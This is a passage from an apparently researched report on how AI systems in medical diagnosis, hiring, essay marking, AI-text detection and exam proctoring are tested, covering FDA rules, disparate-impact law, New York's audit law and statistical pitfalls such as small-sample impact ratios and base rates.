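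EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22 per cent for those who could not. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

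These gaps are large, and simulation is a fair way to find them. Everyone faces the same cases, the right answers are known, and mistakes harm no patients. The system's results on the emergency cases show that its skill is not limited to medical puzzles. The comparison favours the system in one respect, because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists.

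None of the journal's cases involves a healthy patient, so they cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. The simulation also doesn't test how the system copes when people leave out information, which caused much of the trouble in Bean's study. MAI-DxO may cope better than an ordinary chatbot because it asks its own questions, but a trial would need to test this. EconoTimes also notes that the MAI-DxO study did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes.

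Microsoft plans such a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the trial will cover triage in emergency waiting rooms, where many patients will have nothing seriously wrong.

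Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests, but nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data.

### What the FDA reviews before sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and software can count as a device. For most reviewed devices, the provider shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so two triage tools could be measured against different predecessors. New kinds of device and those with the highest risk need more evidence. The FDA sets no general pass mark for the sensitivity or calibration of AI tools.

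A provider that expects to change its software after release can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes, how the provider will test each one and what results it will require. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the provider can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could cover retraining a model on each hospital's records, as Epic does with its sepsis model. This is one of the few current practices that require a provider to write down a pass mark before it sees the results, although the provider proposes the mark itself.

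Some clinical software never reaches the FDA. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, explains that Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment;
- it works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines;
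- it supports a health professional's decision and does not make it;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it remains a device. Software for patients or their carers generally does too, according to CITI Program, a research training provider.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in January 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the agency was adding requirements that were not in the law and holding back useful products. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, concludes that the revision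 and a companion document on wellness products allow more technologies to be sold without review. The day after issuing the two documents, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

The fourth condition treats software as safer if a doctor can check its reasoning, but a doctor with six minutes per patient may not check. Only a test with working clinicians could show whether they do. Testers could, for example, plant wrong recommendations in simulated cases and count how many the doctors catch. Exempt software can be sold without such a test, so the buyer may be the first to run one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

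## Tests for hiring and other employment systems

Employers never find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so testers cannot count the good candidates a hiring tool missed. Wong and colleagues could count missed sepsis cases because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. For hiring tools, testers have to ask the narrower questions of whether the tool predicts who will do the job well and whether it selects some groups at lower rates than others.

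A tool can pass on one question and fail on the other. If the supermarket's tool picked warehouse staff by lottery, it would select men and women at the same rate but would not predict how well they do the job. If it ranked applicants by how much they could lift, it might predict loading speed well but select few women. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much lifting the job requires, which may be little if the warehouse has forklifts.

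### Whether the tool predicts performance

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court linked a hiring requirement's effect on different groups to its relevance to the job. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for the effect of a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group more than others. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) applies the question of job relevance to AI screening: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission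 (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which accept three kinds of evidence that a selection method is job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes the definitions:

| Kind of validity | What the employer shows | Warehouse example |
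|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of work behaviour | High scorers later make fewer picking errors |
| Content | The test is representative of important parts of the job | Applicants pick and pack a sample order |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for success in the job | A questionnaire measures carefulness, and careful staff do better |

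For a tool that reads CVs, the first kind is usually the most convincing, because reading a CV is unlike any part of warehouse work, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the supermarket hires the top 30 per cent by score. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people hired will be only about 0.28, because their scores are all similar. It would be even lower for an employer that hired a smaller share of applicants using the same tool. A common test therefore has to either specify how laboratories correct for this or have recruiters judge applications without seeing the tool's scores, so that some low scorers are hired too.

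The measure of performance can also be wrong. If supervisors underrate older workers, a tool trained on their ratings will predict those ratings accurately and repeat the bias. Counts of workers' errors are better evidence where they exist, but few office jobs produce such clear measures.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of eight AI platforms, shows the risk of testing for bias alone. Some of the models that looked unbiased were matching keywords and could not meaningfully assess a candidate.

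### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate.

If a hiring tool puts forward 30 of 100 men and 4 of 20 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold has little statistical basis. A committee advising California's fair employment agency chose it in the early 1970s as a compromise between members who wanted 70 per cent and members who wanted 90.

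If the tool selected one more woman, the women's rate would rise to 0.25 and the ratio to 0.83, which passes. A result that one applicant can change is weak evidence about the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.26 to 1.68, so the data are consistent with a tool that selects women at about a quarter of the men's rate and with one that favours women. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.43, which means that if sex made no difference, a gap at least this unusual would occur by chance about four times in ten.

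A fair tool can also easily fail. If it selects exactly 30 of the 100 men, and each of the 20 women also has a 30 per cent chance of selection, it will select four or fewer women about 24 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men were selected from a pool a hundred times as large, the interval for the ratio of those rates would narrow to 0.61 to 0.73, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference.

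Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because they flag even small differences when samples are large. With 50,000 men and 50,000 women, selection rates of 30 and 28.5 per cent differ far more than chance would explain, yet the ratio is 0.95. Under the Guidelines, agencies may discount a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and may act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A shared baseline would need both the ratio and its confidence interval, plus a minimum number of applicants per group.

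It would also need a fixed cut-off score. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and women's average is half a standard deviation lower. The tool is the same in every row below, and only the employer's cut-off changes.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 51% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.32 |

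At the generous cut-off, the tool passes the four-fifths guideline even though it rejects women at more than twice the rate of men (22 per cent against 10). If a provider tests at a generous cut-off but sells to employers who interview one applicant in twenty, its test does not cover the cut-off those employers will use.

### What remains of the guideline in law

An impact ratio below 0.80 has never settled a case by itself. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Testers can look for such an alternative to an AI tool by running several versions and checking whether one predicts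 performance as well as the others with a smaller disparity.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal results regardless of likely intent. It would treat aptitude tests and similar requirements as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It also objected to the paperwork. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

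Its main argument is a serious objection to using a ratio as a pass mark. An employer that fears a bad ratio may start choosing people by race to improve it. New Haven threw out a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. A provider could also meet a 0.80 minimum by giving each group its own cut-off score, which Title VII forbids. It is safer to respond to a low ratio with a validity test and a search for alternatives than to reject the tool automatically. Equal selection rates can also conflict with other measures of fairness, a problem best known from policing tools.

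The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the federal government has largely stopped bringing them. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC had already decided to end investigations based on disparate impact. The agency then sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. No final rule had appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office dropped its references to the Guidelines from 31 July but still expects agencies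 to use job-related, professionally developed selection methods, according to NT Lakis.

The EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, one specialist calls this ironic because employers also use such data to defend themselves.

### New York City's common test

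New York City has gone furthest in making every employer run the same bias test. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. This makes audits easy to compare, but it compares groups at the middle of the ranking, while employers hire from the top. If the two groups in the last table were the same size, the median method would give a ratio of 0.67, but a cutoff that only 5 per cent of men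 passed would give 0.32.

Combining sex with race produces 14 groups, and comparing each with the group that happens to have the highest selection rate exaggerates the gaps. Suppose each group has 50 applicants and a perfectly fair tool gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance of selection. By chance alone, the highest group's rate will typically be about 41 per cent and the lowest about 19, a ratio of about 0.46. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which reduces the noise but also excludes some of the people employers most often overlook.

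The audit does not cover age or disability. It does not test whether the tool predicts performance, so a tool that chose candidates by lottery would get an excellent result. It also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

Many tools don't have to be audited. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A supermarket whose recruiters glance at the tool's top ten candidates and then read a few CVs may decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. The European Commission's guidelines would class the same tool as high-risk. The city's law also doesn't cover software that monitors staff or recommends dismissals.

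Auditors normally work from records of real use, and may use test data when there are too few records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets them exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. The law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can sometimes rely on records pooled from several of a provider's customers. Pooling enlarges the sample but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 of each. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67 at the first employer but 0.83 in the pooled records.

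In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's weak points. Their firm sells software for these audits, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but the gaps are visible in the rules themselves.

Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to observe. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover their tool. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

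In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering the first two years of New York City's Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A complaints system was bound to work poorly here because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool ranked them.

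New York showed that a city can write one formula and apply it to very different products. A successor law would have the harder task of stopping employers from deciding whether their own systems are covered and requiring a test of the cut-off they use.

### Changing only the name

An impact ratio can be low because the tool treats groups differently or because the applicants differ. Testers can distinguish these causes with a name-swap test, in which they give the tool the same CV under different names. Economists first used this method on human recruiters. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that CVs with White-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

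The test is cheap enough to run on language models at a large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés and 48,048 pairs of male and female ones for each model, and measured the gap in callback rates in percentage points. Only pairs in which the model calls back one candidate and not the other contribute to the gap. For example, if a model called back only the White candidate in 300 pairs and only the Black candidate in 180, the gap would be 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 0.7. An ordinary employer could not detect a gap this small from its own records.

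Studies disagree about which groups language models favour in hiring. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than comparable men and Black men scored lower, enough to change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that also reviews the hiring research, cites a study of 750,000 prompts in which models favoured White female-sounding names. Another study found that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt.

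The most carefully designed study in that review is *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), by Vohra and Ravikiran, who registered their analysis in advance and covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for making so many. Without that correction, 36 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one false positive, even if names had no effect. They also found that whether a model was asked to rate each applicant or rank applicants against one another made about as much difference as the names did.

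Anyone writing a standard should give that result more weight than the null result, because a provider could choose the test format that makes its model look best. A tool that ranks applicants should be tested on how it ranks them.

A test that compares only men's CVs with women's could miss the effect of including a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared named CVs with nameless ones. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had either a male or a female name, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score with either kind of name. Both effects would matter to an employer that removes names from some applications but not others.

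### What a name-swap test misses

A name-swap test checks whether a hiring tool treats otherwise identical CVs differently when the name changes. A tool that marks down employment gaps passes, because both versions of the CV have the same gap. Its impact ratio for women could still be very low if most applicants with gaps are mothers. A baseline that used only name-swap tests would therefore miss most discrimination through neutral requirements, the subject of *Griggs*.

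Models can also discriminate based on cues other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews research in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and in which nine open-weight models picked up identity from the wording of résumés with the identifying details removed. Names seldom reveal age or disability. Testers can vary graduation dates or add a scholarship for disabled students, but such tests cover only the cues that testers think of.

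A name-swap test also does not measure how the system influences recruiters. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington, *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI. With no AI or an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. These were staged decisions, and recruiters who have to work with the new hire may check candidates more carefully. But the result weakens the common defence of these systems that a person makes the final choice.

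If a system ranks candidates and shows recruiters only the top ten, a tenth of a point can decide which of two candidates they see. Even a small average gap in scores between groups can therefore change who makes the list. Testers should measure which candidates appear on the screen and which ones recruiters then invite. This requires a trial with working recruiters and real vacancies.

### Colorado, California and the Workday case

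Colorado nearly imposed a broader duty than New York's. Its 2024 AI Act would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the governor signed a replacement, which applies from January 2027. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Those duties may help rejected applicants challenge decisions, but they will not produce test results that buyers can compare.

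California has two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, bear more directly on testing. They do not require employers to test for bias, but a court hearing a discrimination case may consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the test was, what it found and what the employer did about it. This gives employers a reason to test well, though those that fear a bad result may still prefer not to test. Employers must also keep the data from automated decisions for four years.

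*Mobley v. Workday* could extend that pressure to providers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Workday denies discriminating. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a software company can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and in 2025 it let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age claims together. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

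None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. But the case depends on claims of age and disability discrimination, the two characteristics that New York's audit leaves out, so a provider that had tested only what New York requires would have no figures on either. The Office of Legal Counsel also expressly excluded age claims from its opinion.

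## Tests for education systems

Testers can check every mark a marking program gives by having teachers mark the same essays. Testing companies have therefore had numerical acceptance rules for automated essay marking for more than a decade. Few other AI systems that affect a student's education have such rules.

| Use | Example of a harmful error | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
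| Admission | A university rejects an applicant who would have done well | Later results of admitted students; impact ratios between groups |
| Marking | A student gets a C for B-grade work and loses a university place | Agreement with careful human markers, overall and by group |
| Placement | A child who needs English lessons does not get them | Missed and unnecessary placements; later progress |
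| Exam monitoring | Software flags an honest student because the camera loses her face | False flags per exam, by group; staged cheating caught |
| Detection of AI-written work | An honest student loses a qualification | False positive rate, by group; AI-written work caught |

Tests of admission systems face the same problem as tests of hiring systems, since a university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Placement systems are easier to test because the children stay at school, where researchers can follow their progress.

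### How closely a program agrees with a marker

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Suppose a teacher and two programs mark five essays out of 5:

| Essay | Teacher | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both programs match the teacher on three essays. But program A is one point out on the other two, while program B swaps the best essay with the worst. To calculate QWK for program A, square the difference on each essay and take the average, which is 0.4. Then do the same for all 25 possible pairings of a teacher's mark with a program's mark. That average, 2.8, is the disagreement to expect if the program handed out its marks at random. The formula is

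QWK = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ random disagreement,

so program A gets 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.8 = 0.86. For program B the averages are 6.4 and 4, and its QWK is −0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), then researchers at the American testing company ETS, set out criteria for using such programs in high-stakes tests:

- the QWK or correlation between program and human marks is at least 0.70;
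- the program's QWK with a human is less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans;
- the average program mark is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human mark;
- within each group of students, that difference is no more than 0.10.

A correlation of 0.70 means the program accounts for about half the variation in human marks (0.7² = 0.49). The group limit is needed because an average can hide a large bias. If a program marks one student in ten half a standard deviation too low and everyone else correctly, the overall difference is only 0.05 standard deviations.

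Texas uses versions of these criteria for its state reading and writing tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that a program alone set the score for about 72 per cent of 9.7 million answers. People marked a random tenth of the answers, plus those the program flagged as unusual or scored with low confidence. In the random sample, the program's scoring met the state's criteria for every question.

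Two features of the Texas test make it easier to pass than that result suggests. For short answers, the state's minimum QWK depends on how closely human markers agree with each other. On one fourth-grade question, the human markers' QWK was only 0.68, so a program could have passed with 0.59, although the one Texas used reached 0.76. The agreement figures also exclude answers that automatically got zero, such as essays of eight words or fewer and essays copied largely from the question paper. These made up about 10 per cent of essays. Most probably deserved zero, but the figures leave out any that did not.

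### When the human marks are wrong

All these criteria treat the human mark as correct, but ETS lists several ways it may be wrong. Markers may let one feature of an essay affect how they judge the rest, judge students by the group they seem to belong to, or apply the scoring rules differently over time. Like a hiring tool trained on biased ratings, a marking program can copy these errors, and doing so raises its QWK.

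*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) reports an extreme example in which demographic features alone predicted students' scores on one essay question with a QWK of 0.81. A program could therefore have passed the 0.70 criterion without using the essays' text. This does not prove that the markers were biased, because some groups, such as students still learning English, may have written weaker essays.

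One remedy is to have several people mark each test essay and to compare the program with the average mark that many markers would give, known as the true score. ETS researchers have proposed a measure for this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − program's mean squared error ÷ variance of the true scores.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports a question on which a scoring program had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.86 and almost the same average mark as the human markers, but a proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) of only 0.25. This means its error was only a quarter smaller than if it had given every answer the average mark. PRMSE has no accepted pass mark yet, and averaging several markers' scores does not remove a prejudice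 they share.

### Language models as markers

Older marking programs learned from thousands of marked answers to the same question. A general language model can mark an essay from instructions alone, so a school can start using one without collecting any evidence that it works.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found quadratic weighted kappas (QWKs), a measure of agreement, from 0.00 to 0.97. Some studies published only their best result, so the typical model may have done worse than the published figures indicate. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found practically no agreement with human markers (−0.04 to 0.02) on one set of university essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports about 0.6 for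 Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is below 0.70.

Bias may be a bigger obstacle than low agreement. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing. The models could identify a correct equation however the student explained it, so the bias was most severe for essays, where schools would save the most time by automating grading.

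Most of these models are well behind current models, which may mark better. Still, the results vary so much that a school cannot assume one model's score applies to another model or another kind of essay. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train markers. But in an article for the education magazine Tes, it judged AI "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking".

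### England's 2020 grading algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical formula then adjusted each school's recent grades in the subject for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

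In Ofqual's worked example, 89 students at a school had taken a subject over three years, of whom 6 got the top grade and 4 failed. If 30 students of similar ability took it in 2020, the formula would predict about two top grades and one fail. The student ranked last would fail, however well she might have done in the exam.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator tested 11 approaches to predicting grades for exams that never took place. It used each approach to predict the 2019 grades from earlier data, then compared the predictions with the real results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, the chosen approach came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary markers award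 the grade a senior examiner would give. A school's social and ethnic mix had very little effect on accuracy.

The tests had a serious gap because they did not measure the effect of teachers' ranking mistakes. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks, and it acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. Measuring the effect would have required rankings made before results day in an ordinary year. The tests also omitted the special rules for small classes. The within-one-grade measure counted a student who deserved an A but got a B as a success, although that difference can lose the student a university place.

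The formula lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' grades by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. It was meant to keep national results in line with earlier years, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the reductions were similar across social groups overall, though larger for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students lower down.

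The students had not sat an exam, so those whose grades were lowered had no exam paper of their own to cite as evidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review* recounts that regulators abandoned the algorithms over "significant inconsistencies" in the results. According to Ofqual, students in England received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

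### Detectors of AI-written work

A false accusation of cheating can have worse consequences for a student than a bad mark. In Tes' *Ofqual: Using AI for coursework risks ‘life-altering’ penalties* (2026), the head of Ofqual warns that students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire A level. AI detectors give only a label and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, while a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, which the student can dispute.

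The best-known evidence of false accusations comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors in 2023. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98 per cent of the non-native essays. The likely reason is that detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product showed a significant gap only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum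 of 300 words.

Newer tests show that false positive rates vary widely between AI-text detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and found rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Professional editing by a person raised one detector's rate from 25 to 32 per cent and cut another's from 17 to 8. These were publicly available detectors at their standard settings, so the figures do not apply to the commercial products that many schools buy. A low false positive rate is not enough to show that a detector works, because one that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

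Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, did much better on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates when only text labelled as AI was counted. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" text and less confident labels were also counted. A common test would therefore have to specify which label and confidence level count as an accusation, and count accusations per student. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of essays and an applicant submits five, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5 per cent.

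As with sepsis alerts, the share of flags that are false also depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 essays:

| AI-written essays | Correctly flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 20 | 18 | About 20 | 52% |

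If the false positive rate were 10 per cent for students writing in a second language, and 100 in 1,000 of their essays were AI-written, the detector would flag 90 honest essays along with the 90 AI-written ones. A pass mark therefore has to set a separate limit on false positives for these students. Essays from before ChatGPT make good test items because people almost certainly wrote them, though they will become less typical of student writing over time.

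### Exam monitoring

Exam-monitoring software watches students through their webcams and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to review. It relies on face detection, which checks whether a face is in view. If the software fails to detect a student's face in poor light, it may record that she left her seat. Matching the face to an identity photograph is a separate task with its own error rates.

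*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined one such product at an American university. The software flagged students with darker skin more often, and women with the darkest skin most of all. Records of real exams cannot fully separate the software's mistakes from differences in behaviour. A controlled test could do so by having volunteers with different skin tones follow the same script in the same room, under both good and bad lighting.

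Testers should count false flags per exam. Suppose the software wrongly flags one group of students in 0.1 per cent of minutes and another in 0.3 per cent. If the errors are independent, about 11 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second will receive at least one false flag during a two-hour exam.

### The UK's standards for classroom AI

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for suppliers to schools and colleges in England. Suppliers should do "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users, including children if they use the product, and test each new version before release. Filters should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including content in other languages or with common misspellings. Products should resist jailbreaks, and suppliers should have robust evidence for their claims.

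The department sets no threshold for passing these tests, such as how much testing is sufficient or how often a filter may fail. It lists automated marking among the uses a product may have but sets no minimum accuracy for it, even though the essay-marking criteria have existed for more than a decade. Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose executives helped to develop the standards, did so in a table on its website. For the department, the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* is collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice.

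Some of the standards would be easy to turn into common tests. For instance, a tutoring product should give hints first and a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. A laboratory could extend OpenAI's maths tutor test by pressing every product for answers to the same 500 homework questions and counting how often each one provides them. Limits on session length would be even easier to test, because the laboratory would only have to check whether a student can get past them.

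### Whether students learn

A tutor that gives only safe, correct answers can still leave students knowing less. The department asks suppliers to publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures, but lets them choose the measures.

The most direct test is to assign students at random to the AI tutor or to their usual way of practising, then give everyone an exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports such a trial with high-school maths students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice sessions but 17 per cent worse in the exam, so a test limited to the practice sessions would have missed the harm. A version designed to give hints largely avoided it, which supports the department's rule on full solutions.

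Such trials are expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 390 students in each group. If they assign whole classes of 30, they may need about 1,500 in each group because classmates tend to get similar results (assuming a correlation of 0.1). By the time the trial ends, the supplier may have changed the underlying model. A workable minimum standard might require one learning trial for each tutoring method, and the cheaper tests, such as the 500 homework questions, for every new version.

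## Tests for law enforcement systems

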